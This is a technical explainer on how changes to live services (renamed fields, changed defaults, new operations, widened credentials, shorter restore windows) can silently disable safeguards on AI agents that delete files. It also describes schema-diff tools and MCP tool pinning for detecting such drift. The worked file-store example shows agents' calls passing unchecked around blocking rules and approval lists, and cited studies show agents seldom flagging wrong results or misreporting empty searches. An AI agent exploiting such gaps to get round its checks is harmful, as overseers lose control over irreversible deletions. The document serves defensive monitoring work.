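# Contract tests, schema comparison and synthetic monitoring for finding drift that weakens AI agent safeguards

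## What a safeguard assumes about a live service, and how a change can break it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software to do things such as search a mailbox, file a ticket or delete a folder. Some of these calls do damage that nobody can undo, so the people who run agents add safeguards. A safeguard is a check outside the model that blocks an agent's action, delays it, asks a person to approve it or makes it reversible. Every safeguard depends on one or more safeguard assumptions, which are statements about a live service that must be true for the safeguard to work. For example, a safeguard may assume that a user can restore a folder for up to 30 days after it is deleted.

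Drift is any change in a live service after someone tested a safeguard against it, and it may occur without an error message or a notice to the agent's operator. Software engineers have several ways to detect it. Schema comparison compares two versions of a service's machine-readable description. A contract test checks that the service still meets the written expectations of a calling program's developers. Synthetic monitoring runs scripted calls against the production service on a schedule. Engineers use these methods mainly to keep client programs running, but a change can undo a safeguard without breaking any client.

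### From the model to the service

A service offers its operations through an application programming interface (API). The API description, usually an OpenAPI document, lists the operations and their schemas, which define in machine-readable form the fields and values a request or response may contain. The program that calls the API is the consumer, and the service that answers is the provider.

A language model usually works from something shorter, the tool definition, which consists of a tool's name, description and input schema as the model receives them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for supplying these definitions. The November 2025 edition of its specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), gives the example of a `get_weather` tool with a one-line description and an input schema containing a `location` field. A server can declare that it will send a notice when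 its list of tools changes.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, trace the path of a tool call. The host, the program that runs the model, sends the server a `tools/list` request and passes the returned definitions to the model. The model responds with a tool name and arguments, which the host forwards in a `tools/call` request. Separately, the host selects the software version, configuration and copy of the server that will execute the request. An ordinary call carries only the tool name and arguments, and doesn't identify the definition the model read or the software version that will interpret the call. Its meaning can therefore change between when the model writes it and when the service runs it.

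Most safeguards sit between the model's answer and the service. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail system for agents that call tools, the host intercepts each call before it reaches the tool and treats it as untrusted data. The host validates the arguments and takes the facts it needs from the service's records, so the model cannot get past a check by claiming that a customer has already approved. Even a check this well placed depends on the arguments meaning what its author thought they meant.

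Schemas record little of that meaning. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public OpenAPI documents. Only 7.5% of the parameters listed their permitted values, 15.2% had any constraint that a program could check, and 29.4% had no description at all. The team also sent deliberately faulty values to live commercial services from 27 vendors. All 111 faulty calls returned an error where the schema held a checkable constraint, but 44 of 61 failed silently, with a normal-looking answer, where the constraint was stated only in prose. A 30-day restore window is the kind of fact that a service states in a help page rather than in its schema.

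### A file-store agent and its three safeguards

Suppose an agent manages a company's cloud file store and clears out old project folders. Its main operation is `delete_folder(path, permanent=false)`. The service moves the folder to the trash if `permanent` is `false` and destroys it if `permanent` is `true`. When a call omits the field, the service defaults to `false`. The operator has set up three safeguards.

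- The host blocks any call that contains `permanent=true`. This rule assumes that `permanent=true` is the only way to ask for irreversible deletion, and that every other call to `delete_folder` leaves the folder in the trash.
- The host holds certain operations until a person approves them. It works from a fixed list, which includes `delete_folder` and `share_folder`. The approval step assumes that the list names every operation that can destroy or expose files, and that each operation does what the approver believes it does.
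- The service keeps deleted folders for 30 days. Every two weeks a member of staff reviews the agent's deletions and restores any mistakes. This assumes that the folder is still in the trash on the day of the review.

All three depend on assumptions that an operator is less likely to write down: every call passes through the check on its way to the service, the agent's credential can do no more than it could on the day of the test, and the test account behaves like every other account.

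When an assumption breaks, the safeguard can fail closed, which stops the action, or fail open, which lets the action through unchecked. Failing open is harder to notice because it doesn't interrupt work and prompt complaints as failing closed does, so the operator may learn of it only from the damage.

### Eight changes to the service

1. The provider renames `permanent` to `mode`, with the values `trash` and `purge`. The text `permanent=true` no longer occurs in any call, so the rule never fires, and a call with `mode="purge"` fails open past it, with only the approver left in the way. A stricter rule, under which a call must contain `permanent=false` to pass, would fail closed and stop every deletion written in the new form. An agent that still uses the old definition sends `permanent=false`, and then the outcome depends on how the service treats an unknown field. Li and colleagues sent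 an undeclared parameter to five endpoints: one rejected it, and four ignored it and returned normal results. Five endpoints are a tiny sample, but an operator clearly cannot count on a rejection.

2. The default becomes permanent. The call `delete_folder(path)`, the same in every character as the day before, now destroys the folder. It contains no `permanent=true` for the rule to match, the approver sees a familiar request, and the reviewer finds an empty trash. All three safeguards fail open at once. Kim and Kang document the pattern in released software, where one omitted field makes a new code repository private under one version of a server and public under another. A host that writes `permanent=false` into every call avoids the problem.

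3. The provider adds an operation, `batch_delete(paths)`, which deletes many folders in one call. The approval list does not contain the name, so the approval step fails open. It would fail closed only if the host withheld new tools from the model until someone had reviewed them.

4. The provider shortens the restore window from 30 days to 7. No operation, field or response changes. If the agent deletes folders at a steady rate, about half of them are beyond recovery by the time of the fortnightly review. The restore safeguard fails open.

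5. The provider moves the endpoint to another server address. Suppose the operator enforces the checks in a proxy, a relay that inspects traffic to the old address. If the company network blocks every other address, deletions stop and the safeguards fail closed. If the agent's software follows a redirect and the network allows it, the calls go round the proxy and the safeguards fail open.

6. An administrator widens the agent's role, and its credential gains the right to purge the trash. The API has not changed at all. Until now the service refused such requests from the agent, so nobody put the purge operation on the approval list. It now works without approval, and it ends the restore window on the spot. Both safeguards fail open. New rights can also bring new tools into the model's view: the July 2026 edition of the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), permits a server to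 return only the tools that the caller's credential allows.

7. Deletion becomes asynchronous. The service answers at once that it has accepted the request and deletes the folder later. The broken assumption is that a successful answer means a finished deletion. A host that waits for confirmation in the old form stalls, which is failing closed. A host that takes any successful answer as completion carries on. A person who tries to undo a mistake a minute later finds nothing in the trash to restore, and the folder disappears when the job runs. In that case the restore safeguard has failed open.

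8. The provider introduces the new default from change 2 to only 5% of accounts, as a gradual rollout. In those accounts every safeguard fails open as before, and in the rest nothing happens. The assumption at fault is that the test account stands for the others. An operator who tests with one account picked at random has a 95% chance of seeing the old behaviour and concluding that all is well.

The changed default and the delayed deletion are both problems for the approval step because a person approves a call as it appears on the screen, but its effect can change. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* tested approval methods on 1,377 valid tool proposals from real models in four simulated domains. Approval by tool, by session or by argument let through effects broader than those approved in 7.8% of proposals. Approving the fully resolved arguments worked better, but it was applicable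 in only 49.0% of cases, and unsafe effects still got through where a default argument was involved. The 7.8% figure is specific to those test domains and is not an estimate for production systems. The results do suggest that giving approvers more information will not fix a safeguard whose assumption has failed.

### Harmless to clients, harmful to safeguards

API engineers sort changes by their effect on existing clients. A breaking change can make an existing client fail. An additive change, such as a new operation, field or permitted value, leaves existing calls valid. A behavioural change alters what a call does without changing its schema. These categories work well for judging compatibility, but they do not show whether a change makes an agent less safe.

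The moved endpoint and the asynchronous deletion are likely to break some client programs, and so is the renamed field if the service rejects unknown fields. The errors appear in a log, and an engineer investigates. The other five changes are the changed default, the new operation, the shorter restore window, the wider credential and the partial rollout. With these, every existing client still gets a valid answer to every call, but a safeguard fails open. The eight changes are constructed examples, so these counts don't show how often each kind occurs.

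A client fails when something it needs from a service disappears. A safeguard can also fail when something new becomes possible, because it relies on the service not offering certain capabilities, such as a second way to delete a folder or a right to purge. Clients have no reason to test for such additions. A change that API engineers would approve as compatible therefore still deserves review by whoever owns the safeguards.

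A rename can break clients and also stop a safeguard from blocking what it should. The team might see the errors, update the agent to send `mode`, and forget to update the blocking rule, which still matches `permanent`. Fixing the client stops the errors, which were the only visible sign that anything was wrong.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, make a related distinction between loud and quiet breakage in programming languages and databases. Loud breakage raises an error, as when a function has been removed. A quiet change alters a result while every call still succeeds. For instance, `sum()` in a newer version of Python returns a more accurate figure that no longer matches the totals stored in a ledger. The team took 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite and measured how many wrong repairs would pass a pre-release check. A check that ran only typical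 inputs let through 41.0% of them. Adding one input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, cut that to 6.5%. The study did not cover web APIs, so the percentages do not transfer to a file store, but the mechanism very probably does. An operator who repeats the agent's usual calls after an update, always with `permanent=false` spelled out, will never test the default.

### What counts as early

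Operators want to hear of drift early, and the word can mean three different things.

An alert can come before release only if the provider publishes a new description, a preview version or a notice in advance, or if the operator's own company runs the service. An alert before the agent's first affected call comes when the change is live but the agent has not yet done anything whose outcome depends on it. An alert before harm comes when the agent has made affected calls but somebody can still reverse them.

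The time between these moments depends on the change. Under the new default, the first affected call destroys the folder, so an alert after that call is too late. With the shorter restore window, a mistaken deletion stays recoverable for a week, so an alert on the third day still leaves four days to restore the folder. `batch_delete` may go unused for a month before the agent first picks it.

Detection delay is the time between a change taking effect and the alert about it. Suppose the agent deletes two folders an hour around the clock and the operator runs a perfect check once a day. If a change takes effect at a random time, the next check is 12 hours away on average, and the agent deletes 24 folders before then. If the change is the new default, those 24 folders are lost. If it is the shorter restore window, a daily check is enough. An operator therefore has to set the acceptable delay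 for each assumption separately.

### Why a working agent is a poor alarm

The agent could monitor the service itself, since it calls the service all day, reads every answer, and can write to a human when something looks odd. Experiments from 2026 show fairly clearly what an agent notices.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the simulated services of a benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked through 24 multi-step tasks in 1,920 trials. In each faulty trial, a tool failed once in one of four ways: it timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. A separate language model, which did not know whether a trial contained a fault, judged from the agent's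 next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human coder in 85.9% of the trials both coded.

| What the tool returned | Share of trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result, no fault | 26.8% |

The bottom row is the background rate of complaint, so a plausible wrong value raised it by only 32 points. When Kraishan instructed one pair of models to check after every call whether the result was as expected, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Models that reason at length before answering had a detection rate 9.3 points lower than their counterparts that do not. The tasks were simulated and the six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may well do better in absolute terms. Kraishan also counted a problem as missed if the agent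 noticed it but did not mention it.

When a field was renamed, agents treated the rejected parameter as a problem in 91.2% of trials, and their final results differed from those of fault-free runs no more than fault-free runs differed from each other. This is only partly reassuring, because the fault occurred only once and repeating the old call would also have worked. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested renames that stayed in place and included the new names in the definition the model read. On 300 tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, renaming and reordering parameters lowered accuracy by 0.007 (about two tasks), misleading old examples in the descriptions lowered it by 0.013, and adding a single similar tool to the list lowered it by 0.047. None of the changes in this experiment altered the tools' real behaviour, and the researchers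 devised them instead of collecting them from actual updates.

That robustness helps the agent complete its task, but it is mostly bad for the safeguard. If an agent reads the new definition, switches from `permanent` to `mode` and finishes its work, the blocking rule cannot match its call, and the success rate on the dashboard does not change. The relative harm done by an added tool is also a concern for the safeguard, because it means that models sometimes choose the new tool, which in the file store is `batch_delete`.

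Operators can make the agent even more robust to drift, but doing so can make the drift harder to notice. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a repair layer that checks each call against the current schema, returns a structured list of errors to the model and lets it try again. Under drift, this raised accuracy from 0.717 to 0.813 on the 300 tasks and from 0.580 to 0.805 on a second set of 200. The team warns that the layer could also mask a malicious tool added to the list, and advises operators to check where new tools come from. The layer would hide a legitimate rename in much the same way, unless it logged each repair and someone read the log.

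Results from live services are worse than those from simulated ones. Li and colleagues report 94 agent runs that ended with an empty answer from a commercial search service, typically because the model had used a reasonable word that wasn't in the vendor's vocabulary. The agents tried a different value in 11 of these runs and never recovered a real result. In 41% of the runs, they told the user that no matching records existed. Li and colleagues disclose that they work for the company whose platform relayed the calls. The services only looked things up and never deleted anything.

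Even these experiments overstate how well an agent would detect broken safeguards, because they put something wrong into the answer. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test workbench for agents that use MCP, includes renamed fields and outdated values returned without an error, and an agent passes if it flags the defect. *SSCBench* (2026) adds that two test runs can contain the same fault and end the same way even though a later call exposes the contradiction in only one of them. An agent that clears out old folders has little reason to open the trash afterwards. Under the changed default, it receives the same accurate confirmation as the day before, so it has no defect to flag and reports that it has deleted the folder.

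## Comparing two versions of an API description

If a provider publishes an API description, an operator can look for drift without relying on the agent or sending test calls to the service. The operator saves a copy of the description when somebody tests the safeguards, fetches the current copy on a schedule, and runs a program that lists the differences. Several free tools do this, but they rank each difference by how likely it is to break an existing client, which is a poor guide to which safeguards have stopped working.

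### How a comparison runs

oasdiff is an open-source comparison tool for OpenAPI documents. The README that Tufin published for an earlier version covers most of the procedure. Suppose that in the file store's description `delete_folder` is the operation `POST /folders/delete`, with `path` and `permanent` as fields of a JSON request body.

1. The tool loads both documents from disk or from a web address.
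2. It resolves references. An OpenAPI author can define a schema once and point to it from many places. If `delete_folder` and `delete_file` both point to a shared schema named `DeleteOptions`, the tool reads that schema in both places, so a change to it appears under both operations.
3. It matches paths and then the operations within each path (the HTTP methods, such as GET and POST). An operation that exists only in the new document counts as added. By default oasdiff treats `/folders/{id}` and `/folders/{folder_id}` as the same path with a renamed parameter. A move from `/api/v1` to `/api/v2` needs an explicit option, without which the whole API appears to vanish and a new one to replace it.
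4. Within each matched operation it compares the parameters, request body, responses and security requirements, down to single schema keywords such as a type, a maximum or a default.
5. It gives each difference a class, such as "error" or "warning".

The fourth and fifth steps produce very different reports. Nordic APIs' *Using oasdiff to Detect Breaking Changes in APIs* shows both, generated from the project's test files. The full list of differences contains a new POST operation, a reworded parameter description and a deleted server address, with no assessment of any of them. The breaking-change report, run on a different pair of files, has four entries, all removals.

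The operator also has to choose which old copy to compare against. If the tool compares today's description with yesterday's, each change appears in only one report, and someone who overlooks it won't be alerted again. Comparing with the copy from the day of the last safeguard test is better, because a difference then stays in the report until somebody tests the safeguard again and saves a new copy.

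### Compatibility as set inclusion

The idea behind the breaking class has an exact form. A request schema defines a set of valid requests, and a response schema defines a set of permitted answers. Call the request sets *Q*-old and *Q*-new, and the answer sets *A*-old and *A*-new. The new version is compatible with existing clients if

*Q*-old ⊆ *Q*-new and *A*-new ⊆ *A*-old.

Every request that was valid under the old schema must still be valid, and every response the service may now give must be one the old schema allowed. A provider may therefore expand the set of requests it accepts and reduce the set of responses it can return.

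Take two versions of the request schema for `delete_folder`. The provider has added an optional field, `mode`, and has changed the default of `permanent`.

```yaml
# old
type: object
required: [path]
additionalProperties: false
properties:
  path: {type: string}
  permanent: {type: boolean, default: false}
```

```yaml
# new
type: object
required: [path]
additionalProperties: false
properties:
  path: {type: string}
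  permanent: {type: boolean, default: true}
  mode: {type: string, enum: [trash, purge]}
```

The line `additionalProperties: false` means that a request may contain no fields other than those in the list.

| Request body | Valid under the old schema | Valid under the new schema |
|---|---|---|
| `{"path": "/a"}` | yes | yes |
| `{"path": "/a", "permanent": true}` | yes | yes |
| `{"path": "/a", "mode": "purge"}` | no | yes |
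| `{"path": "/a", "mode": 7}` | no | no |

The change is compatible because every old request is still valid, but it lets two dangerous requests through. The request in the third row permanently deletes a folder without containing `permanent=true`, so the operator's blocking rule doesn't match it. The request in the first row now destroys the folder because of the new default, and the set comparison cannot detect this. In JSON Schema, which OpenAPI authors use to write these definitions, `default` is a comment for the reader and not a constraint, so the request is valid in both versions.

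Without the `additionalProperties` line, adding an optional field is strictly a breaking change. JSON Schema then permits any undeclared field with any value, so `{"path": "/a", "mode": 7}` was valid under the old version but is invalid under the new one. This surprised Aparecido, who filed the bug report *Adding non-required property is considered a breaking change* about the tool openapi-diff. Ben Sayers replied with the same reasoning and suggested `additionalProperties: false` to avoid the alert. The sample report for compaREST, a comparison tool on the Haskell package site Hackage, also lists a newly declared request field as breaking.

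The reason for this alert has little to do with the safeguard. The tool flags `mode: 7`, which no agent is likely to send. The dangerous request, `mode: "purge"`, was valid under the open schema both before and after the change. Very likely the old service ignored the field, as most endpoints did in the small test by Li and colleagues, and the new service acts on it.

For responses, the rule is reversed, and the old set of permitted answers must include the new one. Suppose deletion becomes asynchronous and the permitted values of a `status` field in the response grow from `trashed` to `trashed` and `accepted`. The new set is larger, so a tool that follows the rule reports a breaking change. This warning is useful for both the client and the restore safeguard. Narrowing a response does not trigger a warning. *Wrong classifications for response.body.scope.add and response.body.scope.remove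 result-type-finder*, another openapi-diff report, describes a response field `age` that once allowed any value and now must be a number, which the tool counts as a non-breaking change.

Whoever wrote the safeguard's argument rule had the requests in *Q*-old in mind and did not consider those found only in *Q*-new. The rule is therefore safe from new request forms only if *Q*-new ⊆ *Q*-old, which is the reverse of the client's condition. Meeting both conditions requires the two sets to be equal, and even then a changed default can defeat the rule.

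### Checking inclusion exactly

It can be hard to decide whether one schema accepts every value that another does, because schemas can combine ranges, text patterns, alternatives and negations. Suppose a request field `keep_days` changes from "an integer from 1 to 30" to "either 7 or 30". A tool that compares the schemas keyword by keyword finds that the minimum and maximum are gone, which looks like a loosening, and that a list of values has been added, which looks like a tightening. In fact the change only tightens the schema, because the old version already accepted both 7 and 30.

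Andrew Habib, Avraham Shinnar, Martin Hirzel and Michael Pradel presented an exact method for comparing schemas in *Finding Data Compatibility Bugs with JSON Subschema Checks*, at the ISSTA software-testing conference in 2021. Their checker first rewrites both schemas into a small standard form. For example, a field that may be text or null becomes a choice between two single-type schemas. The checker then compares schemas of the same type, using a separate procedure for each type: intervals for numbers, containment between patterns for text, and a field-by-field recursion for objects. In tests on thousands of real schemas, every answer it gave was correct, it answered for most pairs (the paper reports 93.5% recall), and it found 43 previously unknown bugs in popular software.

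An operator can run this kind of checker twice with the arguments swapped, once to test whether old requests still work and once to test whether new ones have become possible. openapi-diff already does part of this. The output in Aparecido's report contains a "difference schema", which describes the values found in one version but not in the other. Someone writing an argument rule needs this kind of description of newly valid requests. Neither approach helps with the default, which a tool has to compare separately.

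### How tools rank the same changes

Five changes matter most to the safeguards in the example: a changed default, a new optional field, a new operation, a new permitted value and a changed security scope (a named permission, such as `files.write`, that a credential must have before the service accepts a call). The tools give matching results for very few of these changes.

openapi-diff has three classes. npm's *OpenAPI Diff*, its page on the JavaScript package registry, defines them as breaking, non-breaking and unclassified, and gives new paths and new methods as examples of non-breaking changes.

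openapi-changes has only two, breaking and non-breaking. pb33f's *OpenAPI change detection*, from the tool's publisher, counts the addition of a parameter as breaking. Its definition of breaking also includes cases where a user who expects the same results must change their code, which would cover a changed default. The general tendency of the engine is different. A code comment in pkg.go.dev's *model* (2026), the reference page for that engine, reads "I can't think of many scenarios that adding things should break anything", and the documentation describes the original built-in behaviour as removals breaking and additions not.

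oastools grades changes by severity. erraggy's *breaking changes*, its guide, puts new optional parameters, changed defaults and new permitted values under "warning", the class for changes that typically leave clients working but may affect behaviour. New endpoints fall a step lower, under "info".

GraphQL, a query language for APIs with its own schema format, has an explicit category between breaking and safe changes. Its JavaScript reference library, graphql-js, has one function that finds breaking changes and another that finds "dangerous" ones. The second reports a changed default for an argument, a new optional argument or input field, and a new permitted value. These changes leave existing queries valid but can alter what they do or return, so this category comes closest to what a safeguard owner wants. Neither function reports a new operation.

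oasdiff has a separate rule for every one of the five changes. pkg.go.dev's *checker* (2026) lists several hundred rule names, without the severity of each. Users have found the levels confusing. dublintech, in *Info*, a question on the project's discussion page, wanted to know whether "info" meant breaking or non-breaking, and a reply recommended running the tool to see the level of each check. An operator should do that for the installed version before relying on any threshold.

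| Change | Set-inclusion rule | oasdiff rule name | oastools | graphql-js |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed default in a request | no difference | `request-property-default-value-changed` | warning | dangerous (arguments) |
| New optional field in a request | compatible if the old schema was closed, otherwise breaking | `new-optional-request-property` | warning (parameters) | dangerous |
| New operation | compatible | `endpoint-added` | info | not reported as breaking or dangerous |
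| New permitted value in a request | compatible | `request-property-enum-value-added` | warning | dangerous |
| New permitted value in a response | breaking | `response-property-enum-value-added` | warning | dangerous |
| Changed security scope | outside the rule | `api-security-scope-added`, `api-security-scope-removed` | not among its warning examples | no scopes in the schema language |

Other sources also disagree about which changes are breaking. Lucca's *breaking changes*, a provider's policy page, says that a new permitted value is not breaking but may still break a customer's parser. Swagger Spec Compatibility's *Errors description* lists the same change as an error when it occurs in a response. None of that tool's eight rules covers a changed default, a new operation or a scope. API Evangelist's *What counts as a breaking change?* classifies a changed default as breaking. An operator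 who replaces one tool with another may therefore lose an alert that a safeguard depended on, even though both tools are meant to detect breaking changes.

### Additions that get past a rule or a list

Comparison tools usually rank removals as most severe and additions as least severe, so `batch_delete` and `mode="purge"` fall at the bottom. People and build systems often never see changes at the lower severity levels. openapi-diff returns a failing exit code only when it finds a breaking change, so an automated job that relies on the exit code will pass a description that adds `batch_delete`. According to pkg.go.dev, the standard compatibility check in oasdiff runs only the rules at warning and error level. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that runs oasdiff on changed descriptions, also ignores anything below a warning by default. An operator who keeps these defaults is monitoring for changes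 that break clients, and may get no alert when an approval step stops working.

Scopes show the reversal most clearly. Suppose purging the trash requires the scope `files.admin`, which the agent's credential lacks. If the provider adds a further scope to `delete_folder`, the agent's deletions fail with an error, so the safeguards fail closed and somebody will investigate. If the provider instead lowers the requirement for purging to `files.write`, which the agent already holds, no client gets an error and the agent can now empty the trash. Client engineers worry about added requirements, but removing the `files.admin` requirement is worse for this safeguard.

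This differs from an administrator widening the agent's role, one of the changes to the file store described earlier. Comparing API descriptions cannot detect a new grant, because a description lists the permissions an operation requires, not the permissions a particular credential has.

### Three rules for the file store

Several tools let an operator change the ranking. oasdiff reads a file of severity levels, and openapi-changes reads a file named `changes-rules.yaml`. Each entry in `changes-rules.yaml` marks an addition, modification or removal as breaking or not. The following file uses the format in pb33f's *Configuring breaking changes* and marks the changes that matter to the three safeguards as breaking.

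```yaml
# Rule 1: new operations (approval list)
paths:
  path: {added: true}
pathItem:
  post: {added: true}
  put: {added: true}
  patch: {added: true}
  delete: {added: true}

# Rule 2: new request forms and defaults (argument rule)
schema:
  properties: {added: true}
  enum: {added: true}
  default: {added: true, modified: true, removed: true}

# Rule 3: permissions (approval list, restore window)
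securityRequirement:
  scopes: {added: true, removed: true}
```

The first rule reports `batch_delete` whether it appears as a new path or as a new method on an existing path. The second reports the new `mode` field, an additional value such as `mode="shred"`, and the changed default of `permanent`. The third reports the lowered requirement for purging.

A small mistake in this file can disable a rule without an error. pb33f warns that openapi-changes ignores schema rules nested inside an operation, which is an easy mistake to make because OpenAPI documents are nested the same way. To check for this, the operator should add a fake `batch_delete` to a copy of the description and confirm that the alert appears.

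These rules apply to the whole document, including search results and profile pages that have nothing to do with deletion. In a hypothetical but plausible case, the description has 60 operations, four of them on the approval list, and the provider publishes two releases a month. Each release adds one operation, three optional request fields and one permitted value, spread evenly over the API. None of these additions would break a client, so a policy that reports only removals would produce no alerts, while the file above would produce ten a month.

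A short script can reduce the number of alerts. Each oasdiff change record contains the rule name, path and operation, so the script can keep every new operation and drop new fields and values on operations that no safeguard covers. With the invented figures used here, the two monthly alerts for new operations remain. The eight for new fields and values are spread evenly over 60 operations, and safeguards cover four of those, so they add about one alert every two months. The total falls from ten alerts a month to about 2.5, and at 15 minutes per review, the monthly review time falls from two and a half hours to about 40 minutes. An operator who can get the provider's older descriptions would get a better estimate by running the rules over the past year's versions.

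Most of the 2.5 alerts will turn out to be harmless. Alert precision, the share of alerts that correspond to a failed safeguard assumption, will be low for rules this broad. Low precision is acceptable with `delete_folder` because a single missed change can destroy folders, but it would not be acceptable for an agent that only reads.

The host can also make some of the alerts less urgent by checking each outgoing `delete_folder` call against the old schema, with `additionalProperties: false`, and rejecting any call that doesn't match. It then blocks a call with `mode="purge"` even if the service would accept it. This enforces the condition *Q*-new ⊆ *Q*-old at the host. The alert about a new field then means only that the agent may soon need an update, and the reviewer can handle it next week. The changed default still needs quick review, unless the host sets `permanent=false` in every call.

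An operator may skip ranking differences by severity on a first look or for an API with few releases. The reference page for oastools on pkg.go.dev describes a mode that reports every difference in meaning without ranking them. Someone who knows the safeguards can read a short list of differences faster than they can write rules to rank them.

### When the description is missing, late or incomplete

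This comparison requires a written API description, which some interfaces lack. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (Lercher, Glock and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 practitioners at 11 companies about APIs between services. All 17 documented their ordinary request-and-response APIs with OpenAPI and related tools. On average, these APIs made up 66.8% of the communication between services. Another 22.6% consisted of events, messages that one service publishes and others pick up. The teams generally did not document events formally because they considered them internal. An agent working inside such a company may trigger deletions through an event that has no description. If the agent gets its tools through MCP, the operator can at least compare the tool definitions.

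Other descriptions are published after the release they describe. Suppose the provider updates the public document two days after each release and the operator fetches it every hour. The average detection delay is then about 48 and a half hours, and an agent that deletes two folders an hour has deleted 97 by the time of the alert. Fetching the document every minute would save only one of them. Some providers publish a new description before the release, so the same hourly fetch gives the operator advance warning. It helps to find out when a provider publishes before choosing how often to fetch.

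A description generated from the code can still miss changes in the service's behaviour. All 17 practitioners whom Lercher and colleagues interviewed generated their descriptions automatically, but a generator reads the parts of the code that declare fields and types. If the code declares `permanent` as an optional boolean and a configuration file decides what happens when it is absent, a change to that file will not alter the generated document. Detecting changes like this requires a test that observes what the service does. Generation can also cause false alarms, because when the provider upgrades the generator, the new version may rename or reorganise shared schemas while the service behaves as before.

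Finally, much of what a safeguard depends on appears only in free text or is missing from the API description. Li and colleagues found that few parameters in public OpenAPI documents list their permitted values. When a parameter doesn't, the provider can add a value without changing the schema. If the provider mentions the 30-day restore window in an operation's description, a comparison can at least show that the wording has changed. oasdiff can leave descriptions out of the comparison, which many engineers will want because wording changes often, but the operator should include them for the few operations with safeguards. The operator can also use `changes-rules.yaml` to mark a modified description as breaking, so that a person has to read the new wording.

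How often a description disagrees with its service depends on how the provider produces the description, so a general error rate cannot be assumed to cover these gaps. The interviews by Lercher and colleagues did not measure how often such disagreements occur. An operator can estimate the local rate by taking a random sample of statements about the operations with safeguards and checking each one on a test account. If 60 randomly chosen statements all prove correct, the true share of wrong ones could still be as high as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. It is better to check every one of the few statements on which a safeguard directly depends.

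Reliable figures for the accuracy of the tools themselves are just as hard to find. The results of Habib and colleagues concern pairs of schemas, but a full comparison also has to match paths, resolve references and rank the differences. The npm page for openapi-diff claims "a high level of accuracy" but gives no number. OpenAPITools maintains a separate tool with the same name. Its issue list contains reports that the tool marked incompatible changes as compatible and ignored changes in a child schema when the document referred only to the parent. These reports don't show how often a tool goes wrong, but an operator can reproduce the cases they describe. If `DeleteOptions` inherits from another schema in the file store's description, the operator should edit that schema in a test copy and see whether the tool reports the change under `delete_folder`.

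## Pinning and comparing the tool definitions that agents see

An agent that uses the file store through MCP works from tool definitions. The developer of the MCP server can rewrite these while the provider's API description stays the same, so the operator has to save and compare them as well. This is usually less work than comparing whole API descriptions. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random and got 195 to start. The median server among those 195 offered eight tools, although one offered 300.

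### How the host gets its tool list

A server's answer to a `tools/list` request can run to several pages. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the newest edition of the specification (July 2026), allows the list to vary with the caller's credential but not from one connection to the next. An operator who wants to see what the agent sees must therefore fetch the list with the agent's own credential. Comparing the lists may then also reveal that an administrator has widened the agent's role, because extra tools appear.

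A server may also send a notice when its tools change. The absence of a notice is weak evidence that nothing has changed, for several reasons:

- The specification recommends the notice but does not require it, even from a server that has declared the feature.
- The server sends it only to clients that have opened a subscription stream and asked for this type of notice.
- The July edition removed the redelivery of missed messages over HTTP, according to its list of changes, Model Context Protocol (2026). A notice sent while the stream is down is probably lost.
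- The rule covers changes to the list of available tools. It does not state whether a new default inside an existing tool counts.

When a notice does arrive, it contains no details. The host has to fetch the list again and work out what is different.

The host may also be working from an old copy of the tool list. Each response now includes the length of time the client may treat it as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, the accepted proposal for this feature, describes this time as an estimate. The server may change its tools sooner, and a client may keep using an expired copy if it cannot reach the server. If the server marks the list as public, a shared gateway may pass one cached copy to every user. A scheduled check should therefore ask the server directly, and the host should separately check the copy it is about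 to give the model. McCaffrey also warns that if the list changes between page requests, a tool can be duplicated or missing, so a program should fetch the whole list again before raising an alert about a missing tool.

### No version numbers, and hints instead of guarantees

MCP versions are identified by date, and every request now includes the version the client uses, but tool definitions have no version field. A definition can contain a name, title, description, icons, input schema, output schema and annotations, and the changes listed for July 2026 do not add a version. MCP Hangar's *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)* (2026), a design record for software that intercepts MCP traffic, describes a proposal to make servers publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026 and is not among the July changes.

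The July edition also introduced a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a protocol feature and removing it. This minimum doesn't apply to tools, so a server's developer can still delete or redefine one overnight. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises companies to give every tool a named owner and to record its version themselves.

Annotations are optional labels for a tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post by the protocol's maintainers, explains the four that bear on risk: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If a server omits them, the client should assume that the tool writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to call again and reaches outside systems. Clients must not trust annotations unless they trust the server.

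This rule was a compromise. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers let each client decide how much weight to give annotations, and they advise developers to rely on other controls for safety guarantees.

Even a trusted server's labels can drift. Suppose the host asks for approval whenever a tool has `destructiveHint: true`, and a developer changes the label on `delete_folder` to `false` by mistake. The host stops asking, so the safeguard fails open. If the developer deletes the labels altogether, a host that follows the cautious defaults asks more often, so the safeguard fails closed. A fixed approval list kept by the operator is safer than one derived from these labels. Labels are also often missing.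 Afsar found none on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in the sample, and every server labelled either all of its tools or none.

### Pinning a definition

Pinning means storing a hash or copy of an approved definition and raising an alert when the live one differs. A hash function turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and in practice any change to it produces a different value. The following Python code calculates a pin with SHA-256, a common hash function.

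```python
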